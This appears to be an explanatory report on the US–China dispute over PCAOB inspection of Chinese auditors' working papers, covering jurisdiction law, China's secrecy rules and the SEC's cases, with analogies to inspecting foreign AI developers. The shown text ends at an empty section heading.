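# Inspecting AI Developers in Another Country: Lessons from the US–China Dispute over Audit Papers

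## What does inspecting a company abroad involve?

A company that sells shares in New York takes on duties under American law, even if its offices, staff and files are in another country. Checking that it meets those duties is harder than imposing them, because officials would have to read the files, question the employees or walk through the building on another state's territory. International law forbids that unless the other state agrees.

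The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines the auditors of companies listed in the United States. For more than a decade, it could not inspect the Chinese firms that audited Chinese companies listed there, because China withheld the firms' audit papers, citing state secrecy. China gave the PCAOB access in 2022, after Congress passed a law that threatened to bar the companies from US markets. A government that wanted to inspect an AI developer in another country would face the same kind of obstacle, so the audit dispute is a possible precedent.

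### Making law and enforcing it

Lawyers distinguish a state's authority to make rules for people and conduct (jurisdiction to prescribe) from its authority to compel obedience to those rules (jurisdiction to enforce). Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, adds a third category, the authority of courts to apply law to a case, and explains that lawyers keep the categories separate because different rules govern each.

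The classic source for the distinction is the 1927 Lotus judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. In 1926 a French steamer, the Lotus, collided with a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. The Permanent Court rejected France's argument that Turkey needed a specific rule of international law allowing it to try him. It held that a state has wide discretion to apply its laws and its courts' jurisdiction to acts abroad unless a rule prohibits it. But a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it.

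The same judgment gives an example much closer to inspection. The court wrote that if a warship came upon a collision and sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to investigate or take evidence, this would undoubtedly break international law, because a ship at sea has the same standing as the territory of the state whose flag it flies. So collecting evidence counts as an exercise of power even if nobody makes an arrest.

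The judges in the 1927 case split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided it. *Dissenting Opinion by Mr. Moore* records the split, though Moore's own objection concerned a single article of the Turkish penal code. States have since become more cautious than the court was about making law for conduct abroad. According to Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law*, they now tend to point to a recognised link, such as territory, nationality or a threat to their security. The ban on enforcement abroad has lasted much better. Ryngaert writes that a state may not inspect facilities, make arrests or seize evidence abroad without consent.

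Consent usually comes through treaties or working arrangements between authorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2016) gives practical and diplomatic reasons why US criminal investigators need at least the host country's acquiescence, and preferably its help. But joint searches with foreign officials must stay within US constitutional limits, at least when they involve Americans.

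A large grey area lies between legislating at home and sending officials abroad. A regulator can, from its own office, order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over records the company keeps in another country. US courts issued many such orders in the second half of the twentieth century, which caused friction with Europe, and banking supervisors elsewhere later copied the practice. Ryngaert considers its legal basis still unsettled. Collecting evidence from foreign computer networks raises the same difficulty. Breaking into a network probably violates the ban on enforcement abroad, but logging in with validly obtained credentials may count as an act on the investigating state's own territory.

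A state with a big market can also attach conditions to entry. Foreign technology companies that want customers in the European Union must follow its data protection rules, and they then change what they do elsewhere. Critics see this as rich countries imposing their preferences on poorer ones, though Ryngaert finds that governments have protested less than one might expect. US audit law works similarly.

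### What an auditor's papers contain

A company's managers draw up its accounts. An auditor, an independent accounting firm, then tests the accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture of the company's finances. The auditor checks samples of transactions, asks banks and customers to confirm balances, reads contracts and challenges the managers' estimates. Investors see the opinion but almost none of this work.

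The audit working papers are the record of that work. The PCAOB's *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires them to contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded, and to see who did the work, who reviewed it and when. The auditor must also keep information on significant issues that contradicts its final conclusions, including records of how the team resolved disagreements. It has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the final file, and must then keep it for seven years. It may add to the file later, with a date, a name and a reason, but may not delete anything. If the file leaves doubt about whether the team performed a test, an oral explanation alone is not enough to resolve it.

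An audit is unusually easy to inspect because the rules require the auditor to document it for an outsider who may read the file years later. But the file also holds abstracts or copies of the client's significant contracts, its correspondence, and details that identify individual payments. A regulator that inspects the auditor therefore learns a good deal about the client and its customers, some of which may be state bodies. This is how China's secrecy laws became part of the dispute.

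### How foreign auditors came under US inspection

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. As Ettorre recounts in a commentary, the Act set up a central board, the PCAOB, to register auditors, inspect them and police their conduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, oversees the board.

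Section 106 of the Act covers foreign auditors "in the same manner and to the same extent" as American ones, because an American who buys shares in a foreign company depends on the audit opinion just as much as one who buys shares in a domestic company. When the PCAOB launched its system in 2003, many people asked it to exempt non-US firms. It refused because exemptions would be inconsistent with its mandate to protect investors, according to the board's own account in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Board Determinations* (2021).

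The PCAOB enforces the system through registration. A firm must register before it may issue an audit report for a US-listed company or play a substantial role in preparing one. In its application, the firm signs a consent to produce documents on request and accepts that its registration depends on continued cooperation. The firm has therefore agreed to inspection in advance, but its government has not, and the dispute with China arose from that difference.

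An inspection is a routine check. The PCAOB must inspect a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. The board chooses which audits to examine and assesses the firm's quality control system. Its inspectors may see and copy any record the firm holds and interview the firm's people. An investigation follows up a suspected violation and gives the board stronger powers. It can require testimony, demand working papers wherever the firm is based, and ask the SEC to issue a subpoena. If a firm refuses to cooperate, the board can suspend or revoke its registration, which ends its US business.

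Congress tightened the rules on documents in 2010. Under the U.S. Code's *Foreign public accounting firms*, a foreign auditor must produce its working papers when the SEC or the PCAOB asks, must name an agent in the United States who can receive the request, and must answer to US courts if it refuses. An American auditor that relies on a foreign firm's work must get that firm's agreement to hand over its papers. The same provision allows US officials to accept the papers through a foreign regulator instead.

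The softer approach worked with most countries. The PCAOB told the SEC that, with rare exceptions, foreign regulators had cooperated, usually under arrangements that avoided conflicts between the two countries' laws. But it would not accept such a conflict as a general excuse from registered firms, so a firm whose government forbade disclosure had to break one country's law or the other's. The host government also had reason to worry that papers leaving the country for a routine check could end up with a prosecutor. The PCAOB must keep what it collects confidential, but it may share the material with the SEC and, in some circumstances, with the US Attorney General and other authorities.

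The value of access also depends on how well the inspector uses it, and the PCAOB is weaker in 2026 than when it fought for entry to China. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes how the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget sharply and made it reduce its staff. Inspection remains by far its largest activity, and the law still requires a public report on each one. In the reports of August 2026, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four biggest firms fell to 8 percent, from 20 percent a year earlier. The post doubts that auditors improved so fast and suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process. In June, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the board's chair,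 Demetrios Logothetis, had outlined plans to revamp the inspection programme.

### Records, people and places

An inspector abroad may need records, people, or places and systems, and a host state can block each in a different way.

A firm can send copies of its records abroad without a visit from any foreign official, so the host country has to forbid the export if it wants to stop it. People can answer questions by video or in a third country, but they and their families usually live under the host's law, and a threat of prosecution will silence most of them. To see a building or a data centre, an inspector must either travel there, which requires the host's consent, or use a network connection that someone inside has agreed to provide.

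Audit firms are among the easier companies to inspect. Nearly everything the PCAOB needs is in the working papers, and inspectors use interviews mainly to understand them. The firm's premises matter mainly because the papers are kept there. An inspector probably could not learn as much about an AI company from its files.

### AI developers, model weights and verification

A frontier AI developer, or AI lab, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI and Anthropic are American examples, and DeepSeek is a Chinese one. Training is a very large calculation, run on specialised chips in data centres, that gradually adjusts the model to improve its answers. An inspector might want to know how much computing went into a model, what the company's safety tests found, or how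 well the company guards against theft. The staff who know these things may work in one country while the data centres are in another, so inspectors may have to persuade two host states, rather than one as in the audit dispute.

Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and there can be hundreds of billions of them or more. Anyone with a copy of the weights, some fairly ordinary software and enough computers can run the model. Unlike working papers, weights aren't written to be read, so an inspector learns little by looking at them and generally has to run the model and study how it behaves. Copied weights also give away the product itself, whereas a copied working paper gives away information about a business. If a developer publishes its weights, as some do, a foreign government can test the model at home without asking anyone.

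Verification means checking whether a party does what it has promised or what a rule requires, using evidence that does not depend on trust. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues study how states could check one another's compliance with an agreement about AI. They call the state being checked the Prover and the state checking it the Verifier. The Verifier can do some of the work alone, such as using satellite images to follow the construction of data centres, but such methods reveal little about what the computers inside are calculating. To learn that, the Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation, and the Prover may believe that the openness required would make it less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues put much of their hope in chips, because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. They judge that states cannot yet verify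 compliance with rules about the computations in data centres, and that about five years of serious effort could change this.

### The comparison and its parties

The United States gained access to Chinese audit firms by making inspection a condition of listing on its stock exchanges, and then negotiating the terms of access with the Chinese government. Whether the same method could open a foreign AI lab to inspection depends partly on technical matters, such as whether an inspector can test a model without being able to steal it, and partly on what each of the three parties stands to gain or lose.

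The inspecting state wants unfiltered evidence and wants to choose its own targets. The host state wants to protect its secrets and its authority over its own territory, though it may also want its companies to keep their foreign investors or customers. The inspected firm wants to keep doing business in both countries and can be punished by either, so it may privately welcome a deal that it has no power to make. In the audit dispute, these interests made a deal possible because the Chinese auditors had clients whose shares traded in New York, and the Chinese government had reasons to keep them there. Exclusion is a weaker threat to an AI developer that earns little in the inspecting country, and the host government risks more by admitting inspectors if it regards the developer's weights as a strategic asset.

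## Why did China withhold audit papers?

Chinese auditors told US regulators that handing over their audit papers could break Chinese law and put their staff in prison. The laws they cited existed, but in the early 2010s the written rules were less strict than the instructions the firms said Chinese officials had given them orally. China later passed legislation that was as strict as those instructions.

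*Expert Report of Donald Clarke* (2013) examines the legal arguments made by the Chinese affiliates of five international accounting networks in the SEC's case against them. The SEC's enforcement lawyers paid Clarke, a professor of Chinese law in Washington, so his report is one side's evidence. It is still a careful reading of the rules at the time, and it often quotes the firms' side.

### State secrets and archives

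China's State Secrets Law, as revised in 2010, protects information whose disclosure would harm the country's security or interests. Bloomberg Law's *The Impact of Chinese State Secrecy Laws on Foreign-Listed Companies* (2014) lists the protected subjects as major policy decisions, the armed forces, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, and national security and criminal investigations. The law also covers any other matter that the state authorities decide to treat as secret. "Economic and social development" could describe much of what a large company does, and the law does not define how much harm a disclosure must cause.

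The organisation that produces a secret is supposed to classify and mark it. In an audit, the client should therefore mark any secret document before giving it to the auditor. An auditor who is still unsure whether a document is secret can check with the client or ask the local branch of the State Secrets Bureau to decide.

Clarke accepted, however, that the authorities might still consider an unmarked document secret, so an auditor could send a file to Washington in good faith and learn afterwards that it contained a state secret. KPMG's Chinese affiliate said that it had asked the bureau for a ruling to remove this risk, but that the bureau had refused because it took such requests only from government bodies. BDO's affiliate said that it had sought approval from the finance ministry, the secrecy bureau and the archives bureau, and had received none.

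Clarke thought the bureau's refusal violated Chinese law, which lets any "unit" (almost any employer) apply. He may well be right, but that argument was of little practical use to a Chinese accounting firm. His criticism of the firms is stronger. He found no evidence that any of them had asked the clients concerned whether the requested papers contained secrets, or that the affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young or PwC had approached the bureau. He thought the firms could have judged some papers harmless and handed those over.

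The penalties help to explain why accountants did not send the audit papers. According to Bloomberg Law, illegally supplying state secrets to a foreign body is punishable by ten years in prison, by life if the circumstances are "especially serious", and possibly by death if they are "extremely abominable". The law does not clearly define either phrase. Foreign accountants face the same charge as Chinese ones, and a foreign organisation's office inside China counts as a foreign recipient. An accountant deciding whether to send a file would have weighed a small chance of a very long prison sentence for themselves against a fine or suspension for their firm.

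The Archives Law gave the firms a second objection. It defines archives as records that are valuable to preserve for the state and society, and forbids taking them out of mainland China without permission. China Daily's *Archives Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), an English text of the current law, shows that the ban now also covers sending archives over the internet.

An auditor's notes on a private company's invoices are not obviously archives in this sense. The Chinese authorities issued rules in 2009 that treated them as archives, but Clarke found no sign that the firms had ever done so. If they had, they would have employed archivists, regularly delivered papers to official repositories, and asked permission before destroying a file or sending one to Hong Kong. PwC's affiliate had a policy of keeping paper files for ten years, and the policy did not mention the Archives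 Law.

The firms' lawyers also overstated the criminal risk. Several wrote that exporting archives without permission could be a crime. Clarke replied that the criminal law punishes this only for archives that belong to the state, and that no firm had claimed its papers belonged to the state. There was also a procedure for getting permission, though the applicant had to submit a copy of the papers. So the Archives Law could delay a transfer, but these firms' staff risked prison only under the secrecy law.

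### The 2009 rules and the spoken ones

In October 2009, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and the country's secrecy and archives authorities issued rules applying these laws to companies selling shares abroad. Clarke says the rules were a response to concern about foreign regulators' requests to inspect Chinese accounting firms.

Under the rules, working papers that auditors created in China had to stay there. The law firm Han Kun's *境外上市监管* (2022), which compares the 2009 text with a later draft, shows that the specific ban on exporting papers without approval covered those involving state secrets, state security or vital interests. A listed company also needed approval before giving secret documents to a foreign regulator. If it was unclear whether a document was secret, the secrecy department decided (Conventus Law, 2015).

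The rules treated visits and requests for documents differently. If a foreign regulator wanted to visit, the audit firm had to report this to the CSRC in advance. Chinese regulators then had to lead the inspection, or the foreign regulator had to rely on their findings. If the foreign regulator only asked for papers, the firm needed the secrecy authority's approval to send secrets, the archives authority's approval to send archives, and any other approval that existing law required.

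The SEC had asked for papers, and Clarke could find no written rule requiring the CSRC's approval to hand them over. The paragraph on visits includes a duty to report to the CSRC, but the one on documents does not. Clarke points out that the CSRC helped to write both paragraphs.

Officials' reported instructions in meetings were much stricter. Ernst & Young's affiliate reported that in December 2011 the CSRC's chief accountant told it that Chinese firms could not give papers directly to anyone abroad, "whether those work papers are prohibited by law or not". Deloitte's affiliate said that the CSRC had told it not to hand over documents and had declined to confirm this in writing. But in its letters from the same period, the CSRC only told the firms to obey existing law. Clarke took no position on whether the conversations had happened as described. Bloomberg Law reports that similar informal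 instructions were revealed in a separate lawsuit in Hong Kong, which makes the firms' account more believable.

An audit firm in China needs the CSRC's approval to do securities work, so it could hardly ignore an instruction just because it was oral. Oral instructions were also hard for US regulators to challenge. Clarke spent 27 pages arguing about the text of a regulation, which lawyers can't easily do with an instruction if the person who gave it won't put it in writing.

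China put the practice into law when it amended its Securities Law in December 2019, with effect from 2020. Article 177 allows the CSRC to set up cooperation with foreign regulators, but forbids those regulators to investigate or collect evidence directly in China. Han Kun's *Overseas IPOs* (2022) quotes the rest of the article, which bars any organisation or individual from providing documents "relating to securities business activities" to overseas parties without the consent of the CSRC and the relevant government departments. The rule applies even to documents that are not secret, so from then on an auditor who sent a harmless file to the PCAOB without permission was breaking Chinese law.

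Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, added a similar barrier. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. Whether a routine PCAOB inspection counts as law enforcement is debatable, but Article 177 covered the auditors either way.

### What an audit file could give away

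Most material in an audit file is dull. According to Bloomberg Law, the Chinese accounting profession's guidance lists items such as business licences, articles of association and board minutes. Some of these are already public.

The evidence behind a company's accounts can be more sensitive than the accounts themselves. An oil company's accounts depend partly on how much oil it has in the ground, so its auditor needs evidence for that estimate. China has special rules for secret geological data. A firm that sells equipment to the police or the army may have to show its auditor the contracts, which could reveal what the customer bought and where it was delivered. An auditor checking a navigation company's revenue might keep samples of its mapping data or the terms on which a ministry uses that data.

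State-owned companies are the hardest case. Lee (2022), in *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*, writes that it is hard to say whether the audit papers of large state-owned companies in strategic sectors would indirectly disclose national plans. A company's budget for pipelines or power stations is commercial information, but it may also be part of a state plan if the government owns the company and sets its priorities. In August 2022, two weeks before China agreed to open the audit files, five of the largest state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Lee sees this as a likely sign that the government gave more weight to the risks of sharing data than to the benefits of a US listing.

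None of this shows that a typical file contained state secrets. Clarke knew of no case where anyone had found them in an accounting firm's working papers, and the firms had not cited one. In 2022 a CSRC official said publicly that audit papers generally do not contain state secrets, personal information or companies' large stores of user data. The official was defending the new agreement with the Americans and had a reason to make it sound harmless, but the statement is still hard to reconcile with more than a decade of objections to opening the files.

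### Was the secrecy claim sincere?

The security concern was probably real for a minority of files. During a trial inspection in 2016, the Chinese authorities withheld or blacked out particular papers, which is roughly what one would expect if they were worried about specific contents. Beijing's definition of sensitive information is also very broad. Dang's *China rolls out strict new measures*, a report on rules for applying the latest revision of the State Secrets Law, describes official worries about foreigners obtaining anything from economic statistics to environmental data. Officials with such worries may sincerely see danger in a file that an American accountant would consider routine.

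But secrecy does not explain why the refusal was so broad. If the contents were the problem, the authorities could have removed the secret parts and released the rest. Instead, according to the firms, officials told them to withhold even papers they could legally send. The 2009 requirement that Chinese regulators lead any visit would also do little to protect secrets, since American inspectors could still read the papers. The broad refusal and the visit requirement make more sense if the main objection was to American officials exercising authority over Chinese firms on Chinese soil.

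*The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, Fried and Groswald Ozery's critique of the US delisting law, lists reasons why China might one day block inspections again. Among them, giving way to US pressure could look humiliating and seem to infringe China's authority over its own regulation. People and institutions in China also might not want US regulators looking into transactions that could involve shady payments between business figures and officials.

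The suspicion about shady payments is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The article supports it only with a newspaper opinion piece that Fried himself wrote. Bloomberg Law observes that control over audit papers seemed to tighten after the accounting scandals at US-listed Chinese companies. That timing fits a cover-up, but it fits just as well with a government reacting to a sudden rise in foreign demands for files. The 2009 rules also came before the worst of the scandals, which broke between 2010 and 2012.

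Secrecy law could be convenient for people with other reasons to withhold audit papers. Hong Kong's securities regulator sued Ernst & Young for its papers on Standard Water, a mainland company that had tried to list in the city. The CSRC, the mainland regulator, had already asked the firm's mainland affiliate for the papers on the Hong Kong regulator's behalf. The affiliate refused, citing its duty of confidentiality and the CSRC's lack of jurisdiction over the company. When Ernst & Young argued in court that state secrecy prevented it from handing over the papers, the judge called this "a complete red herring", according to Charltons' *Ernst & Young Discontinues Appeal over Producing Chinese Audit Working Papers*. The firm later dropped its appeal.

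Bureaucratic caution may also explain why China withheld the papers. Fried and Groswald Ozery point out that several overlapping agencies administer the rules on sharing information with foreigners, and that many of them have no incentive to give permission. An official who wrongly approves an export may get into serious trouble, while one who refuses or never replies risks very little. The CSRC had some reason to want Chinese companies to keep their access to American capital, but the secrecy and archives authorities did not share that interest. The Cyberspace Administration, which oversees transfers of data abroad, is directly under the Communist Party's Central Committee and has far more political power than the CSRC. The unanswered applications that BDO's affiliate described fit this explanation well.

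The US replied that more than 50 other jurisdictions allowed PCAOB inspections. After Belgium signed an agreement in April 2021, mainland China and Hong Kong were the only places where the board still reported being systematically denied access. This is good evidence that inspections do not normally endanger a state, but weaker evidence that China was insincere, because many of the jurisdictions that allowed inspections are American allies and have less to fear from what US officials might learn.

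On balance, sovereignty and bureaucratic caution best explain the blanket refusal, although a small number of files did pose a real security problem. These motives matter to anyone who hopes to repeat the American success, because terms of access can address only some of them. Inspectors can agree to read sensitive pages without copying them and to let host officials sit in the room, but neither concession would satisfy someone who wants the files to stay unread.

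A government refusing to let foreign inspectors examine an AI developer could copy most of these laws, including the broad definitions and the power to decide afterwards what was secret. It would find it harder to say later, as the CSRC did of audit papers, that the material was mostly harmless.

### What the 2023 revision removed and kept

The CSRC published a draft revision of the 2009 rules on 2 April 2022, while it was negotiating with the Americans. The authorities issued the final version on 24 February 2023, and it took effect on 31 March. *《关于加强境内企业境外发行证券和上市相关保密和档案管理工作的规定》修订说明* (2023), the CSRC's official explanation, says that the old rules no longer suited cross-border cooperation between regulators and did not cover companies that list abroad indirectly, through a parent company registered outside mainland China. Many Chinese technology companies traded in New York are set up that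 way.

The revision deleted the requirement that either Chinese regulators lead on-site inspections or foreign regulators rely on Chinese results. The CSRC cited international practice in audit oversight as the reason. The revision also removed the distinction between visits and requests for documents. All foreign inspections and investigations must now go through a cooperation mechanism between the regulators, with the Chinese side providing "necessary assistance".

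The deletion got most of the attention because it removed the clearest legal obstacle to an inspection run by Americans. But the revised rules still require working papers to be stored in China, and they prohibit anyone from taking or sending any of them abroad without approval from the competent authorities. The specific export ban in the 2009 rules had covered only papers touching on secrets, security or vital interests.

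The revision also added a category called work secrets, meaning the confidential business of government bodies. Han Kun warns that these have no uniform definition and need not carry a standard mark. They may include any government document labelled "internal", so a company with many government customers could have many in its files.

One change from the draft made the final rules stricter. The draft told companies and auditors to report to the authorities before they cooperated with a foreign inspection or handed over documents. Han Kun's lawyers took this as a sign that responsibility for getting the CSRC's approval was shifting from the Chinese firms to the foreign regulator. The final version instead requires companies and auditors to get the authorities' consent, according to the comparison of the two texts in Han Kun's *境外上市监管* (2023). An American inspector may now lead the work, but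 a Chinese auditor still needs permission to cooperate, and the government can refuse it without changing any law.

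## What did US regulators try before the delisting law?

The American demand for Chinese audit papers grew out of a wave of frauds that came to light between 2010 and 2012. Many of the companies involved had entered the US market through a reverse merger, in which a private company combines with a shell, a public company with little or no business of its own. The shell formally acquires the private company and gives its owners most of the shell's shares in return. The private business then belongs to a US public company without first going through the SEC review of disclosures that an ordinary share offering requires. Chinese companies that did this usually then issued more shares and sent the money to their subsidiaries in China.

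Chinese companies carried out 159 reverse mergers between 2007 and 2010, according to Fried and Groswald Ozery. In 2011 and 2012, more than 50 China-based companies lost their US listings or had to stop trading because of fraud and other violations. The combined market value of the Chinese reverse-merger companies fell by 75 percent, and American investors lost billions of dollars. Honest companies lost value too, and their insiders could then buy out the other shareholders cheaply. But Fried and Groswald Ozery cite a study by Charles Lee and colleagues, which found that Chinese reverse-merger companies did better over the long run than their peers.

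The American authorities could do little to the people responsible, who lived in China and kept their assets there. The auditors' files were a more promising target because they could show whether a company's managers had lied to its auditor or the auditor had gone along with a fraud.

One of the cases involved a seafood company in Fujian. It paid $27 million for a business whose main asset, the know-how for an algae-based drink, had cost $8,600 five months earlier. Investigators wanted to see how the auditor had tested that valuation, according to *In the Matter of BDO China Dahua CPA Co., Ltd* (2014), a decision by an SEC administrative law judge.

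### Longtop and the Chinese regulator

The SEC began by asking the CSRC for help. Both had signed an international agreement under which securities regulators give each other the fullest assistance their laws permit. In June 2010 the SEC asked the CSRC for the Chinese Deloitte affiliate's audit papers on a solar panel maker. The affiliate delivered 19 boxes to the CSRC the following month, but the CSRC did not pass them on. An SEC witness said it gave a "variety" of explanations. Other requests also failed, and some SEC investigators stopped making them.

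A larger case involved Longtop Financial Technologies, which made software for Chinese banks and traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Deloitte's Chinese affiliate resigned as its auditor in May 2011, saying it had found false bank records. The SEC subpoenaed the audit papers, the affiliate refused to produce them, and in September the SEC asked a federal court in Washington to enforce the subpoena.

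In July 2012, with the case still open, the CSRC told Deloitte that it wanted to "resolve the deadlock with the SEC" and asked the firm to search the Longtop papers for state secrets. Deloitte's staff spent about 9,000 hours on this, with the help of keyword searches. The CSRC sent the papers to the SEC in July 2013. The SEC's *Corrected Order on the Basis of Offers of Settlement of Certain Respondents* (2015) says these were the first audit papers the CSRC had ever given it under an international sharing agreement. The CSRC sent more in January 2014, and the court then dismissed the case.

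In the Longtop case, the SEC got most of what it had asked for, but two years late and only after Deloitte and the CSRC had screened the files. It spent those two years in litigation over one auditor's work for one client.

### How US courts weigh a foreign ban on disclosure

American courts do not accept a foreign secrecy law as a complete excuse for withholding evidence. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1987 *Aérospatiale* judgment. Two French state-owned companies had built a plane that crashed in Iowa, and the people injured sued them. A French statute forbade the companies from giving evidence for foreign lawsuits except through official channels. The Supreme Court held that American courts can order disclosure despite such a statute, but should consider the foreign state's interests first.

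The judgment lists five factors to weigh:

- how important the documents are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how far refusal would harm important American interests, and how far disclosure would harm those of the state where the information is kept

Some courts also consider factors such as the hardship to the person subject to conflicting laws, that person's good faith, and the chance that an order would produce the documents.

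Some of the factors favored the SEC's requests for the audit papers, and others weighed against them. The papers were very important to the fraud investigations, and the SEC asked for them by company and often by year. But the auditors had created the papers in China, and the CSRC offered another way to get them, at least in principle. Both governments could also claim a serious interest.

In an earlier Chinese case, *Richmark* (1992), a US appeals court upheld fines of $10,000 a day against a state-owned company. The company had refused to reveal its assets to an American creditor, citing an order from China's secrecy authorities. The court recognised that the fines might not make the company comply, but reasoned that a company that takes up business opportunities in the United States also accepts a duty to obey US courts.

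The balancing test never decided the dispute over the auditors. In *Respondents' Post-Hearing Brief* (2013), the audit firms argued that respect for Chinese law supported a narrow reading of their American duties. But by then the SEC had brought a second case, inside the agency, to punish the firms for refusing. It did not need a court to order disclosure, so the judge in that case considered it irrelevant whether a court would have enforced the requests. In his view, a firm that cannot meet the conditions for doing business in the United States may lose that business, but a court should be more careful about fining a party that someone else has brought before it against its will.

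### The case against the five firms

The second case rested on Section 106 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires foreign auditors to give the SEC their audit papers on request. Between March 2011 and April 2012, the SEC used it to request papers on ten companies from the Chinese affiliates of Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG, PwC and BDO. None of the firms handed over the papers.

The firms said they wanted to help but Chinese law and regulators forbade it. On 10 October 2011, the CSRC and the finance ministry called the firms to a meeting. PwC's head of auditing said the two bodies had never held a joint meeting before. Officials told the firms to refer foreign regulators to the CSRC, and warned of legal consequences, including personal ones, for anyone who released papers without permission. The CSRC then sent letters, which the firms understood as a ban.

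The two regulators came close to a deal over the solar company in the spring of 2012. At the CSRC's request, four Deloitte partners and a Chinese law firm spent about two weeks going through the papers page by page. They found secrets, including technical know-how and unpublished government policy, in a relatively small part of the file, and listed them in a spreadsheet of three to six pages. They generally found none in the bank statements, the confirmations from customers and suppliers, or Deloitte's own findings, which are the papers a fraud investigator would most want to see.

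The CSRC agreed with most of the list, and Deloitte blacked out the passages with a marker at the CSRC's office. The CSRC then offered the file to the SEC on two conditions. On 8 May 2012 the SEC replied that the conditions were incompatible with the help it needed, and the next day it opened proceedings against Deloitte. The two sides resumed negotiations in July without success, and in December the SEC charged all five firms. International Business Times' *US SEC Charges Top Five Accountancy Firms' China Units* reports that the SEC said it brought the charges after exhausting months of negotiations.

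### "Gall"

Judge Cameron Elliot heard the case over 12 days in July 2013 and issued his decision in January 2014. The firms' witnesses had testified that they had no choice, but Elliot found that they had chosen not to comply. He interpreted a "willful refusal" as a decision not to act after receiving a request, so a firm's reasons mattered for the penalty but not for whether it had broken the law.

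Judge Elliot had little sympathy for the firms. They had registered with the PCAOB in the mid-2000s with legal opinions that Chinese law would stop them from cooperating. The PCAOB had told each of them that American law would apply anyway. They then spent years auditing US-listed companies, hoping the two governments would sort the problem out. When the SEC asked for papers, the firms argued that they should be spared because of the money they had invested in the business, which Elliot thought showed "gall".

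The firms had some excuse, since the PCAOB had accepted their registrations knowing what they could not do, and the SEC went on approving share offerings by their Chinese clients. Elliot accepted that fear of harsh Chinese penalties had driven the firms, and he found no intent to defraud. He therefore rejected the permanent ban that the SEC's lawyers wanted. He barred four of the firms from practising before the SEC for six months, and only censured BDO's former affiliate, Dahua, which had already left the US market.

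The bar never took effect. The four firms appealed to the SEC's commissioners and settled in February 2015. Each paid $500,000 and accepted a censure. Fried and Groswald Ozery call the payments token fines, worth less than an average partner's annual pay.

### What the settlement secured

By the time of the settlement, the CSRC had become more helpful. Between October 2013 and March 2014, it sent the SEC papers on five of the nine companies whose files the four firms had withheld. The SEC had not asked the CSRC for papers on the other four. The Progressive Accountant quotes Andrew Ceresney, then the SEC's enforcement director, who cited "substantial recent progress" in obtaining documents.

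But the papers arrived late. The SEC waited almost three and a half years for the solar company's file, and investigations of other companies stalled in the meantime. At a vehicle-leasing company audited by PwC, investigators could not gather enough evidence to bring an accounting case, although they did sue for market manipulation.

The settlement also set out a procedure for the next four years. The SEC would first ask the CSRC for papers and notify the audit firm. The firm would normally have 90 days to declare that it had given the CSRC everything relevant. If it believed that Chinese law required it to withhold anything, it had to list the pages and give reasons, as far as Chinese law allowed. The CSRC would review the list and send the papers to the SEC.

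A firm that failed to make the declaration faced a nearly automatic six-month ban on leading audits of US-listed companies. The SEC could also bring a fast-track case over an incomplete document production, and it could revive the original proceeding if two or more productions were seriously late or incomplete.

These terms gave the SEC a better record of what was missing and gave the firms a strong reason to do their part promptly. But the SEC also accepted China's main demand, that it receive papers only through the CSRC. The near-automatic penalty applied when a firm failed to provide its declaration. If the CSRC removed half a file, the SEC's main remedy was to restart a case against a firm that had done everything it could.

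### Why the SEC did not ban the firms

Chinese state media reportedly boasted that the audit firms were "too big to ban". The four firms and Dahua had issued 265 audit opinions in three years for US-listed companies, all based in China. Four of the firms also audited the Chinese operations of multinationals. A company that cannot file audited accounts cannot stay on a US exchange, so a ban on its auditor could have caused American shareholders large losses.

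Paul Atkins, a former SEC commissioner who became the agency's chair in 2025, made this argument as an expert witness for the firms. He predicted that other Chinese auditors would give up their US registrations to avoid the same fate, and that the companies would have to hire small local firms with little experience of American rules. Investors would then have worse audits or no access to Chinese shares.

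Elliot found these predictions unconvincing. Several smaller firms, most based in the United States, had audited Chinese companies and handed over their audit papers without mentioning state secrets. Some had relied on affiliates in Hong Kong. He also gave more weight to protecting future investors than to the losses of current ones.

He was right that substitutes existed, but the case record suggests they might have been worse at finding fraud. A small Californian firm had approved a fertiliser company's accounts for 2008 and 2009. When Ernst & Young took over, it found signs of illegal acts, told the company's audit committee and was dismissed within months. PwC and Deloitte also lost clients after asking awkward questions. The big firms made mistakes too, and Ernst & Young had to withdraw its approval of an oilfield company's accounts. Still, a ban would have removed some of the auditors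 who had raised concerns.

The SEC's threat was therefore weaker than it looked. Everyone involved knew that carrying it out would hurt American investors, and the settlement showed that the SEC preferred partial cooperation to a ban.

### The firm in the middle

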